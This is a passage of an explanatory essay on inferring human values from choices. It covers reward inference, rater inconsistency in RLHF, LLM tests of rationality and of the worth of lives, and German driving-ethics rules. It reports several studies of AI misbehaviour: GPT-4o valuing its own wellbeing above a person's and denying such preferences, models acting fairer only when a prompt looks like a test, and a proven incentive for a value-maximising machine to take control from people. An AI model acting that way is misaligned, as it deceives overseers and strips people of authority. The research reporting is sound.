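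To show that Occam's razor would actively mislead a machine, they must also show that the sensible explanation is much longer than the artificial ones. They argue for this informally and call it a conjecture. A full account of someone's biases would have to explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers influence what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and nobody has found a simple way to separate values from errors, despite centuries of trying.

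These reasons are weaker than the proof. They suggest that the sensible explanation is long, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest description of it might be that a mind is pursuing certain values imperfectly. If so, the artificial explanations would be slightly longer than the true one. But the third step would still hold. The true values and their opposites would differ in length by only a few bits, and which was shorter could depend on the programming language.

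Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the reversal with a poker hand. Alice has strong cards that only one unlikely holding could beat, but Bob is betting as if he has it. She calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be relying on his confident manner. These aims are opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. Watching Alice play when she already knows Bob's cards could help distinguish them, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that such everyday inference depends on many assumptions about people that we make without noticing.

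### What normative assumptions have to supply

Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which values people are likely to have and what counts as reasoning well. Nobody can derive them from observed behaviour alone. The paper compares this to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is".

At the least, we have to assume that people usually act for their values and not against them. Few people would dispute this assumption, and the noisy-rationality model makes it by requiring b to be positive. If b and all the values changed sign together, b(uA − uB) would stay the same, so no number of comparisons could show which sign is right.

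The next requirement is a list of the influences that count as errors. Nearly everyone would include the choice between the words "saved" and "die", but Allais's gambles are harder to classify. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even an agreed list would not be enough, because removing the effect of wording from the disease problem still leaves a gap that could be anywhere from −1.27 to +0.94. If people have no consistent inner agent beneath their errors, any assumption used to pick one figure partly creates the preference it is supposed to reveal.

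People often agree about when someone is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope to use that agreement. A machine could learn from what people say about their own and each other's mistakes, provided its designers assume that such statements deserve some trust. The designers would also have to decide whose statements to trust, and whether to give everyone the same benefit of the doubt. A system that treated a professor's odd choices as unusual tastes and a labourer's as blunders would rank the professor above the labourer before learning anything about their values.

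Correct assumptions would create another problem. An appendix to the paper shows that a machine that only maximises a person's values does better by taking control from her whenever she is less than fully rational, because it can pursue those values more effectively than she can. Such a machine could treat people as equal in worth without giving them equal authority. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework does not yet capture self-determination.

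### How much harm a wrong model does

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so developers need to know how much a small error in the model can distort what a machine infers about people's values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The discouraging result covers problems with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any model and any set of observations, one can invent a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose values the machine will get badly wrong. The invented person deviates from the model at precisely the actions that appear in the data. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice.

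The encouraging result is that, under a certain condition,

expected squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the person's choice probabilities are from the model's, averaged over the situations she meets. The condition, called strong log-concavity, rules out certain kinds of erratic behaviour. Roughly, making chocolate more rewarding must never push someone who prefers chocolate towards vanilla. The constant c is larger when a person's behaviour discriminates more sharply between different possible values. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the error in the values, so work on better models pays off. But the size of c matters a great deal. If D is 0.01, the limit is 0.04 when c is 0.5 and 2 when c is 0.01. In simulations and in a video game with real players, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors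 in the values.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred values. The two papers are compatible, because the encouraging theorem depends on a condition that Hong and colleagues show can fail, even in a simple navigation task. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would identify the true values if the model were right, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. A developer with a roughly correct model has good reason to improve it, but can't learn from behaviour alone that it is roughly correct.

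Chan and colleagues question whether irrationality makes people's values harder to learn. They simulated people with known values and eight kinds of irrationality, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, and had a machine infer the values. When the machine had the correct model of the irrationality, every kind except a bias based on prospect theory could, at some strength, reveal more about a person's values than perfect rationality did.

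The noisy-rationality formula illustrates why this happens. A perfect chooser always picks A over B, whether A is worth 1 more or 5 more, so her choices don't show how much more she values A. A noisy chooser with b = 1 picks A 73% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second, so anyone who knows b can infer the difference in value from how often she picks A.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever her preferences. One who planned only three steps ahead merged normally unless she cared a lot about speed, in which case she left the road to overtake. They scored the machine's guesses about the driver's preferences by log loss, which is lower for better guesses and is 1.386 for a guess that treats all four sets as equally likely. The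 machine scored 1.383 after observing the far-sighted driver and 0.690 after observing the short-sighted one.

The benefit disappears if the machine has the wrong model. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't see a much larger one further away. A machine that assumes noisy rationality will conclude that the nearby reward is worth almost as much to her as the distant one. In some tests, that assumption led to worse guesses than ignoring the person's behaviour. A model with the right kind of irrationality but the wrong degree of it often did much better than the noisy-rationality model.

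A person who chooses badly is therefore not necessarily a worse source of evidence about what she values. However, the researchers programmed each simulated person with a single kind of irrationality. Real people have several kinds at once, and nobody has a record of their true values to check a model against.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Recent work on ratings tests how well real feedback fits the noisy-rationality model. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the same 150 prompts for an AI system from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They deliberately included many borderline requests. People with more experience of abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower ones. Such traits and their combinations explained only about 7% of the variation in ratings, but Li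 and colleagues argue that the disagreement reflects real differences in values, which safety systems should represent instead of averaging away.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, use the same ratings to ask whether each rater has a stable view. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. In another set of ratings, one person scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

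Three pairs of prompts in the harm ratings made what the researchers judged to be the same request in different words. In about 17% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. Two of the pairs show when this matters for the average:

| Pair of prompts | Raters whose scores differed by over 30 points | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22% | 48 and 49 |
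| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24% | 80 and 65 |

The swings cancelled out for the app, as expected under the noisy-rationality model. Most of the swings for the reactor went the same way, so adding raters would not have removed the difference in ratings. Some raters may have been responding to a real difference between the versions, since only one mentioned ignoring alarms.

The best-known results in the paper come from a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater

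inconsistency = variance of her ratings within a theme / variance expected if the prompts were drawn at random from all those she rated

Raters below the median on this measure gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than raters above it. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and her average harm rating was −0.65. According to the abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

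The appendix gives smaller figures for each half of the raters. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm rating was above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11%) compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The headline figure is close to the sum of the two counts, 28 of 150, which is also the largest number of prompts on which the two halves could disagree. Removing any half of the raters would also flip some verdicts that were already close.

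A more serious problem with the measure is that a rater can score as inconsistent without contradicting herself. Suppose Fay rates five prompts about self-harm 80, 80, 85, 85 and 90, because she dislikes the whole subject. Gus rates them 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90, because some come from people trying to help a friend and others ask for methods. If the variance expected from random prompts is 900 for both, Fay's inconsistency is about 0.02 and Gus's is above 1, though Gus may just have read the prompts more carefully. Li and colleagues deliberately included requests at every level of harm, so a good rater's scores should vary somewhat within a theme. The repeated greetings and reworded prompts are better evidence of unstable opinions than the 18.6%.

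Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. Developers therefore can't avoid inconsistency by choosing raters from particular groups, and the finding doesn't support the idea that some groups have opinions and others only produce noise.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest another reason why errors might not cancel. Many raters work for a few contractors under similar conditions, and some spend long periods reading about violence or abuse. If strain makes them prefer certain answers, such as ones that offer immediate emotional comfort, it could push all their ratings in the same direction. The observed share preferring the comforting answer would be

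p = p₀ + f × d

where p₀ is the share without strain, f is the fraction of judgements people make under strain, and d is the shift it causes. If p₀ is 0.50, f is 0.20 and d is 0.15, the share rises to 0.53 and the reward model's score gap changes by 0.12. Adding more raters under the same conditions leaves that shift in place.

Training can then magnify it. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of producing the comforting answer instead of its rival by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for changing the language model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. This hypothesis comes with a plan for testing it, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data yet showing that strain affects raters in this way.

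### Discounting biased answers

Horter and colleagues propose to keep the noisy-rationality model but give each comparison its own b. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's preferred answer. The formula

b = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

then lowers b as D rises. The threshold t sets where the discounting begins to bite, and k sets how steep it is. Suppose k is 10 and t is 0.5. A choice with D = 0.3 gets a b of 0.88, and one with D = 0.7 gets 0.12. If three raters give a biased answer and one gives an unbiased answer, the biased side has a total of 0.36 against 0.88, so the reward model learns to prefer the unbiased answer. With the same b for everyone, the biased side wins three to one, whatever the value of b.

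The method worked well on a large set of questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. Horter and colleagues created training data in which biased answers beat correct ones three to one. A language model trained on this data with variable b answered 67.6% of test questions correctly, compared with 42.4% before this training and about 1.7% after training with a fixed b. The improvement over fixed b depended on how well the judge detected each bias. It was over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but at most one point for the four that it detected less than 55% of the time.

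These tests used simulated raters and questions with a correct answer. In one well-known example, people read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, which cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The disease problem has no correct answer. The inconsistency appears only when answers to its two descriptions are compared, so a judge that examines one choice at a time cannot detect it.

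Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They reply that they do this only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for the Linda problem, but a weaker one for a preference for certainty or a strong dislike of losses, because researchers still disagree about whether those are errors.

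### Three votes against two

When a developer discounts the answers of inconsistent people, the two halves of the idea of rational equals can conflict. Suppose five raters choose between answers A and B. Three raters with a record of contradicting themselves prefer A, and two consistent raters prefer B. If every vote counts the same, A wins by 3 to 2. If the developer gives the inconsistent raters half a vote each, B wins by 2 to 1.5. The developer has then taken account of the evidence that the raters are not equally reliable, but is no longer treating them as equals.

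Giving inconsistent raters half a vote can be exactly right when there is a correct answer. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes, and the raters make their mistakes independently. The best weight for a rater who is right with probability q is then ln(q / (1 − q)). If consistent raters are right 80% of the time and inconsistent raters two-thirds of the time, their weights are ln 4 and ln 2, and ln 2 is half of ln 4. When two consistent raters choose B and three inconsistent raters choose A, the odds in favour of B are 4 × 4 to 2 × 2 × 2, or two to one. But if the inconsistent raters are right 75% of the time, the odds are 27 to 16 in favour of A, and half votes would still pick B, the less likely answer.

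Weighting raters this way wrongs nobody if the question is, say, which of two drug doses is safe. The raters are providing information about the doses, and presumably they all want the correct one. The developer still needs evidence that the raters are accurate, because someone who misreads every question in the same way is perfectly consistent.

Now suppose A and B are two policies on whether a chatbot should joke about religion, and each rater says which one she would rather live with. Her answer now expresses her own preference rather than a guess about a separate fact. Halving its weight either counts her interests for half as much as another person's, which violates equal worth, or gives her half a say over a rule she will also live under, which violates equal authority. This could happen without anyone intending it. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters with high inconsistency scores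 were more permissive, so a developer who discounted them to remove noise would also make the system stricter.

Harm ratings combine questions of fact and questions of value. Whether an answer would help someone break into a house is a question of fact, and some raters may judge it better than others. How much burglary risk to accept in order to help people who are locked out is a question of value. A single score from 0 to 100 doesn't separate the two, so a developer who weights scores by reliability applies the same weight to a rater's factual judgment and values. Asking the two questions separately would let the developer weight the answers differently.

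For questions of value, a developer can also account for inconsistency without reducing anyone's vote. Suppose each of the three inconsistent raters answers the same question in three wordings and prefers A in two of them. Each then contributes two-thirds of a vote to A and one-third to B, which gives A 2 votes and B 1. The two consistent raters both choose B, so B wins by 3 to 2. If the inconsistent raters had preferred A in nine wordings out of ten, A would have won by 2.7 to 2.3. Halving their votes after this averaging would penalise them twice, because their contradictory answers have already partly cancelled out.

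The average still depends on which wordings the developer chooses. Asking about the disease programmes twice in terms of lives saved and once in terms of deaths would give a different result from doing the reverse, even though each person has one vote in both cases.

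## Tests of language models on human rationality and the weight of lives

Training on people's writing and ratings gives a language model tendencies that its developers may not have chosen. Two of these bear on the idea that humans are rational equals, namely how the model predicts people will choose and whom it favours when it has to choose between people. Researchers can test both by questioning the trained model, much as psychologists question volunteers, but the answers depend heavily on the form of the question.

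### How rational models expect people to be

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (2025), Liu, Geng and colleagues tested five models from 2024. They took 9,831 problems from a psychological dataset, each a choice between two gambles that at least 15 people had answered, and asked the models what a participant would choose. They compared the predictions with people's actual choices and with expected value, the average payout of a gamble. For example, a 40% chance of $20 has an expected value of $8, which is higher than that of a sure $7.

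The table gives correlations for models that reasoned step by step before answering. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

| Whose choices or predictions | Correlation with the higher expected value | Correlation with people's actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
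| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

Reasoning made the predictions much more orderly but hardly more accurate. When GPT-4 Turbo answered without reasoning first, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.41 with expected value, and it seemed to ignore the probabilities in some problems, but their correlation with people's choices was already 0.60. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict how monkeys would choose, and these predictions matched people's actual choices better than its predictions about people did.

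A model could predict the better gamble every time without expecting everyone to be rational. If 70% of people picked the better gamble in every problem, that gamble would be the best guess about any one person. But when the researchers asked what proportion of people would choose each gamble, the models' estimates still leaned towards expected value, though slightly less.

A better objection is that expected value is a narrow standard of rationality. Someone who prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45 gives up $6 on average, but she may dislike risk, which expected utility theory allows. The models did predict that people would follow average payouts more closely than people actually do. Whether the models therefore overestimate human rationality depends on how many of people's departures from expected value are mistakes, which economists still dispute.

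People also overestimate how rationally others choose. Liu and colleagues gave the models a 2017 experiment by Jern and colleagues, in which participants saw someone pick one of several sets of objects and inferred what that person liked. Suppose Hana gives up a bag of four sweets for a bag with a single red one. An observer who assumes that she chose well will conclude that she loves red sweets, while one who thinks she may have grabbed the nearer bag will conclude much less. Psychologists have found that people tend to reason like the first observer, even though their own choices are often inconsistent. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97.

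This shared assumption could make the error hard to notice. If a developer asks people whether a simulated customer is realistic, people may say yes even when it calculates better than real customers do.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put classic psychology questions to 12 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In the first question of one pair, the chooser receives $1,000 and then picks either a sure $500 more or an even chance of $1,000 more. In the second, the chooser receives $2,000 and then picks either a sure loss of $500 or an even chance of losing $1,000. Both questions offer a total of $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the sure option in the first and gamble in the second.

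On six questions about preferences, larger and newer models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of them, and the older Claude 2 to only one. On ten questions about beliefs, where the rational answer follows from the rules of probability, larger and newer models answered more rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro only two. Bini and colleagues conjecture that human feedback teaches models human tastes, while more data and computation make them better at statistics. Telling a model to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility theory reduced its biases only modestly.

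These results don't contradict Liu and colleagues', because a model can gamble like a person and still predict that people will calculate, as people also predict about each other. Many of the questions come from famous papers that are probably in the training data, so a human-like answer could be memorised. Memorised answers are less likely in the prediction test, which uses thousands of gambles.

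Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their results don't show how well current models predict people's choices. Training can correct the error. Liu and colleagues report that when Binz and Schulz trained a language model on the same gambling data, it predicted people's choices about as well as simple machine-learning models built for the purpose.

### Turning paired choices into exchange rates

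A model that made no mistakes about how people choose could still value some lives more than others. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested for this by describing two states of the world and asking models which they would prefer, with "A" and "B" as the only allowed answers. To compare lives, they varied the nationality and number of people in each option. They then used each model's choices to calculate exchange rates, meaning how many lives from one group count as much as one life from another.

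1. They put each pair to the model repeatedly and in both orders, and recorded how often it picked each option.
2. They fitted a utility to every option, with an average μ and a spread σ. The probability of picking x over y is Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both spreads are 1 and the averages differ by 1, the model picks the better option 76% of the time.
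3. For each country, they fitted a curve relating utility to the number of lives, N: U(N) = a ln(N) + b. The exchange rate is the number of lives from one country that gives the same utility as one life from another.

If two countries have the same a, one life from the first is worth exp((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives from the second. For example, if a = 1 and b₁ − b₂ = 2.3, one life from the first is worth about ten from the second.

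Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. Its choices also placed American lives well below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. In a separate comparison of individuals, GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They add that the same model may deny having such preferences if asked directly.

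The formula helps explain why the rates can be so high. If a is 0.1 instead of 1, a difference of only 0.23 between b₁ and b₂ also gives ten to one. A high rate can therefore come from a strong preference between nationalities, or from a slight preference combined with low sensitivity to how many people live. Even within one country, the curve does not give lives equal worth. Going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100, so each additional life counts for less.

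Mazeika and colleagues also studied how consistent the models' choices were. Across 500 outcomes and 23 models, larger models had more definite preferences. The largest had circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in fewer than 1% of the sets of three options that the researchers checked. These models are fairly rational by economists' standards, but GPT-4o still did not value all lives equally.

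Someone later repeated the exercise informally with models from 2025. Grok 4 Fast weighed racial groups and the sexes about equally. GPT-5 weighed racial groups nearly equally, except that it valued white lives at about a twentieth of the others. Among groups connected with immigration, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" first and "illegal aliens" second from last, although the two phrases describe the same people. This is a framing effect like the one in the disease problem. If a model's utilities attach to phrases, the exchange rates calculated from them don't by themselves show how the model weighs the people described.

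### Spelling out who dies

The original prompt mentions only the people who survive. A critic reran the released code with each option also stating who dies, so that if the Americans live, the Japanese die, and the reverse. GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4.

The critic suggested that the original wording invites the model to compare two pieces of news. If you hear that an American has recovered from malaria, you also learn that someone in the United States caught it, which is surprising bad news and might mean an outbreak. News of a recovery in Nigeria doesn't suggest an outbreak. You could therefore prefer to hear about the Nigerian without thinking that Nigerians matter more.

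The original study's lead author replied that the prompts were meant to compare states of the world with a normal baseline, so adding deaths changes the states being compared. He also said that the malaria example doesn't apply because the prompts mentioned terminal illness, which occurs everywhere. These two replies are hard to reconcile. If a recovery from terminal illness carries no hidden information, and saving one group already means losing the other, then stating the deaths explicitly should have changed little, but most of the gap disappeared.

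His other reply was more of a concession. When the models could reason before answering, the exchange rates came much closer to one to one. He compared this to the difference between a person's quick and considered judgements, and said it showed that how a model values an outcome depends on how much computation it uses, not that it has no values. That may be right, but it means a single figure can't represent how much a model values a life.

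### Allowing a neutral answer

A model that values two lives equally cannot show this if it can only answer "A" or "B". In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o about every pair of the 11 countries in the original study, using two rating scales. GPT-4o chose "No preference", the midpoint of the five-point scale, for every pair. A ranking of countries reappeared on the four-point scale, which had no midpoint and so forced the model to favor one side. Bigman and Gray had found a similar pattern in people.

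The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o would treat people equally when it had to act. Developers train models not to rank nationalities openly, and "No preference" is the obvious safe answer to a question that looks like a test of prejudice.

Forced answers have the opposite weakness. A model with no real preference must still choose, and a faint association with a country's name could decide its answer. The order of the options often decides it too, so Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which makes a model that always picks option A look indifferent. But averaging doesn't remove an association that favours the same country in both orders, so that association still affects the exchange rate.

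Khan and colleagues found that other small changes also affected models' answers. When they reversed the order of the answer options on a global opinion survey, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number, models' answers often shifted by more than people's answers typically differ between countries. In another test, models rated job applicants' cover letters, and asking for reasons before the rating changed which style of letter they rated higher. The five models in these tests were from 2024 and early 2025.

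### The same choice inside a task

People rarely ask a model directly which lives it prefers, but a choice between people can come up when they ask it to write something. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) placed paired choices inside four writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script) and also presented them without a task. They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 50 outcomes involving human lives, money, animals, world events and AI. The models could reason at some length before choosing, and the researchers asked about every pair in both orders.

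The broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed between contexts. Rankings from two contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, because a model prefers saving a life to receiving money whatever it is writing. The finer ordering was less stable, and about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, Trhlik and colleagues calculated exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's, with "no change" set at zero. If outcome X has a utility of 2 and outcome Y a utility of 1 in a news article, the rate is 2. If their utilities are 3 and 0.6 in a Reddit post, the rate there is 5, or 2.5 times as large. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest median, at 3.68, and Llama 3.1 8B the lowest, at 1.69.

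The figure of 2.47 covers all kinds of outcomes, so it doesn't measure how much the relative value of lives of different nationalities shifted. The value of human life relative to large sums of money typically changed by a factor of about 1.9. Comparing the largest and smallest of five estimates also exaggerates the effect, since random error alone would make them differ. The average change between any two contexts was a factor of 1.55.

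A companion test, which asked the models to compare countries, suggests that context does more than add noise. In Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context produced a significantly different pattern of choices in 37% of comparisons. Rephrasing the prompt did so in 10%, and changing the setting that controls randomness did so in 5%, about the rate expected by chance.

Context could also change which outcome the model ranked higher. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts. A developer who tested only the version without a task would have missed this.

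### When the model has to work out who someone is

Hospitals and employers often learn people's race or sex indirectly, from a name or a medical history. A model might behave well when a prompt says "a Hispanic woman", because the phrase resembles a fairness test, and behave worse when it must infer the same fact. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, call this performative compliance and test for it in 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1.

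The test used 100 everyday dilemmas, each with two options. Human raters marked which option was better for the person in the dilemma. The model first decided without knowing anyone's race or gender. It then decided again after learning who the person was, either from a label or by solving a logic puzzle with clues such as "A and B have the same gender". The main measure is the share of dilemmas in which the model switched to the option that hurt the person after learning their identity, out of those in which it had first chosen the option that helped them.

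Those harmful switches rose by 4.4 percentage points on average when the model had to solve a puzzle, while switches that helped the person rose by only 0.9 points. The models almost always solved the puzzles correctly, so misidentification can't explain the difference. Shafiei and colleagues conclude that models are less fair when a prompt looks less like a fairness test. That conclusion is less certain given the results for each group, averaged over the 13 models that answered often enough to analyse.

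| Group | Harmful switches with a label | Harmful switches with a hard puzzle | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10.3% | 14.7% | 4.4 |
| Women | 11.2% | 15.1% | 3.9 |
| Non-binary people | 9.4% | 14.3% | 4.9 |
| Asian | 10.9% | 15.2% | 4.3 |
| Black | 10.5% | 13.8% | 3.3 |
| Hispanic | 11.7% | 17.4% | 5.7 |
| Muslim | 8.1% | 12.4% | 4.3 |
| White | 10.1% | 14.6% | 4.5 |

The rise was as large for men as for women, and larger for white people than for Black people. If hiding the label had exposed prejudice against particular groups, we would expect those groups to fare much worse than the rest. Measured by helpful switches minus harmful ones, the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated racial groups widened from 4.0 points with labels to 5.4 with puzzles, while the gender gap narrowed from 2.6 points to 2.2. Differences this small could be due to chance. The results may instead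 show that models treat anyone with a stated label better, including a white man, and that this effect weakens when they have to work out the label themselves.

Solving a puzzle could also disturb a decision for reasons unrelated to identity, so the researchers tested puzzles with no demographic content. In smaller models with downloadable weights, the extra reasoning accounted for most of the effect. The missing label mattered more in the most advanced models, but their shifts were modest, and GPT-4o and the largest Qwen model moved in the person's favour. Replacing the puzzles with culturally distinctive first names shifted most models in the same direction as the puzzles had. The test with names is better evidence about hospitals and employers because they routinely see people's names.

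### Robots that decide whom to help first

Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, replaced fatal crashes with situations a robot might face in a care home, school or hotel. In one, a therapy robot can help either a chief executive or a homeless patient, and whoever waits may lose some mobility. In another, a ticket machine can rebook either a celebrity or an ordinary traveller. They gave nine scenarios to four older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They used four prompt styles and ran each combination 100 times, which produced 57,600 decisions.

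The study tested whether the models' choices reflected differences between national preferences in the Moral Machine data. For example, if Americans favour larger groups more strongly than Japanese people do, a model should save the larger group more often in English for the United States than in Japanese for Japan. The models barely did this. On a scale from −1 (the reverse order) to 1 (the same order), the average agreement was 0.09. Mistral Large did best, at 0.32. Asking models to reason step by step sometimes reduced agreement, while giving them examples of local attitudes improved it more consistently.

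A model can score low on this audit without failing morally. A robot that faithfully copied a country's preference for executives would score well while treating homeless people as less important, even though many of the website's visitors seem not to have endorsed that preference. Ng and Kasneci present the data as a description of attitudes and don't claim that robots should follow them.

The decisions are more informative about equality. In the care scenario about status, GPT-4o chose the homeless patient in all 100 repetitions for 9 of the 16 combinations of language and prompt. In the ticket scenario, it chose the celebrity every time for 14 of the 16. In Chinese, the models strongly favoured the young in most care decisions but leaned towards the old in most decisions about public services. One could defend some of these differences because the people in each scenario have different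 needs, but it is hard to see why fame should give anyone a claim to a ticket.

The position of the options could have influenced these results, because the high-status person was always option A. Ng and Kasneci checked for this by lowering the share of A answers by the same amount everywhere, which hardly changed their measure of agreement. But that measure depends on how the countries rank, and an equal reduction mostly preserves the ranking. Swapping the options would have been a better check. Still, a bias toward A can't explain all the results, since GPT-4o often picked the homeless patient, who was option B.

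### When a test resembles the job

The puzzle study and the robot audit used more realistic situations than a bare question about whose life is worth more, but both still allowed only two answers. Forced choices are a fair test of some uses. If a hospital's software asks a model to choose between two patients and accepts only "A" or "B", the model's answers to forced choices are good evidence of what the software will do, especially if the test used the same prompt and the same kind of patient record. It doesn't matter that the model would have answered "No preference" on another scale, because the hospital has removed that option.

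Forced-choice results are weaker evidence about a chatbot that can decline to choose, ask for more information or suggest a lottery. They also don't establish that a model has a fixed ranking of lives which it would pursue in any setting. A model may well treat a question about 500 imaginary patients differently from a request with real records and a doctor's notes, so an exchange rate from one prompt is best read as measuring the model under that prompt.

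Small preferences can still matter more in a machine than in a person, because a machine may act on them every time. In about half of the combinations that Ng and Kasneci tested, the model gave the same answer all 100 times. Suppose clerks at 100 stations each had to give the last seat to either a celebrity or an ordinary traveller, and 60 chose the celebrity. Ordinary travellers would get the other 40 seats. They would get none if one model with the same slight preference ran every ticket machine and always acted on it.

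## Published rules and design proposals for machines

A designer can stop a machine from acting on a slight preference for celebrities by forbidding it to consider fame. German rule-makers did something similar for self-driving cars. Other designers want machines to work out what the people affected would agree to. Two leading chatbot companies have published documents on how their models should treat users. These texts record what their authors intended, but a finished machine may behave differently.

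### Germany's ban on weighing personal features

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates on automated driving. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), set out 20 guidelines. In the English wording published by iMOVE Australia, one of them rules out "any distinction between individuals based on personal features" when an accident is unavoidable. The features it names are age, gender, and physical or mental constitution.

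The guideline's list includes mental constitution, so a car may not spare a professor instead of a man with a severe cognitive disability on the ground that the professor reasons better. The guideline protects basic equality without relying on any claim about how well people reason. It fits German constitutional law, in which human dignity does not depend on ability. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because shooting it down would treat the innocent passengers as mere objects.

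In August 2017 the German government adopted a plan to implement the guidelines, as Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* reports. Parliament wrote their central idea into the Road Traffic Act in 2021. Under the act, a driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

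A fixed rule resists biased opinion because it does not use opinion data. A designer who programmed a car from the Moral Machine results would have copied the visitors' bias towards executives. The German rule excludes that bias however researchers word their questions, and would do so even if most people sincerely wanted it. The safeguard still depends on the people who write the rule, since a biased commission could have written a biased one.

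The ban also forbids cars to save a child rather than an elderly person, though many people want them to. People can want this without thinking that the old have lower standing, so the ban is stricter than basic equality requires. A legislator could still defend it, because a car cannot distinguish a respectable reason for favouring the young from a contemptuous one, and because allowing cars to use one personal feature makes it easier to add others.

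Ignoring frailty can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a car must hit either a frail man of 80, who would have a 60% chance of surviving, or a woman of 30, who would have a 90% chance. If frailty counts as part of someone's physical constitution, the car is not allowed to consider it. Choosing at random would kill 25 people in every 100 such crashes, while always hitting the woman would kill 10. But that policy would put the whole risk on people who happen to be sturdy.

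The ban applies only to accidents that the car can't avoid. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the commission, discussed in an interview with Just Auto when a car should not differentiate between children and adults. The guideline doesn't stop a car from slowing down near a school because children may run into the road. It also leaves open whether a car that ignores personal features should stay on course or choose at random.

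### Protecting whoever would be worst off

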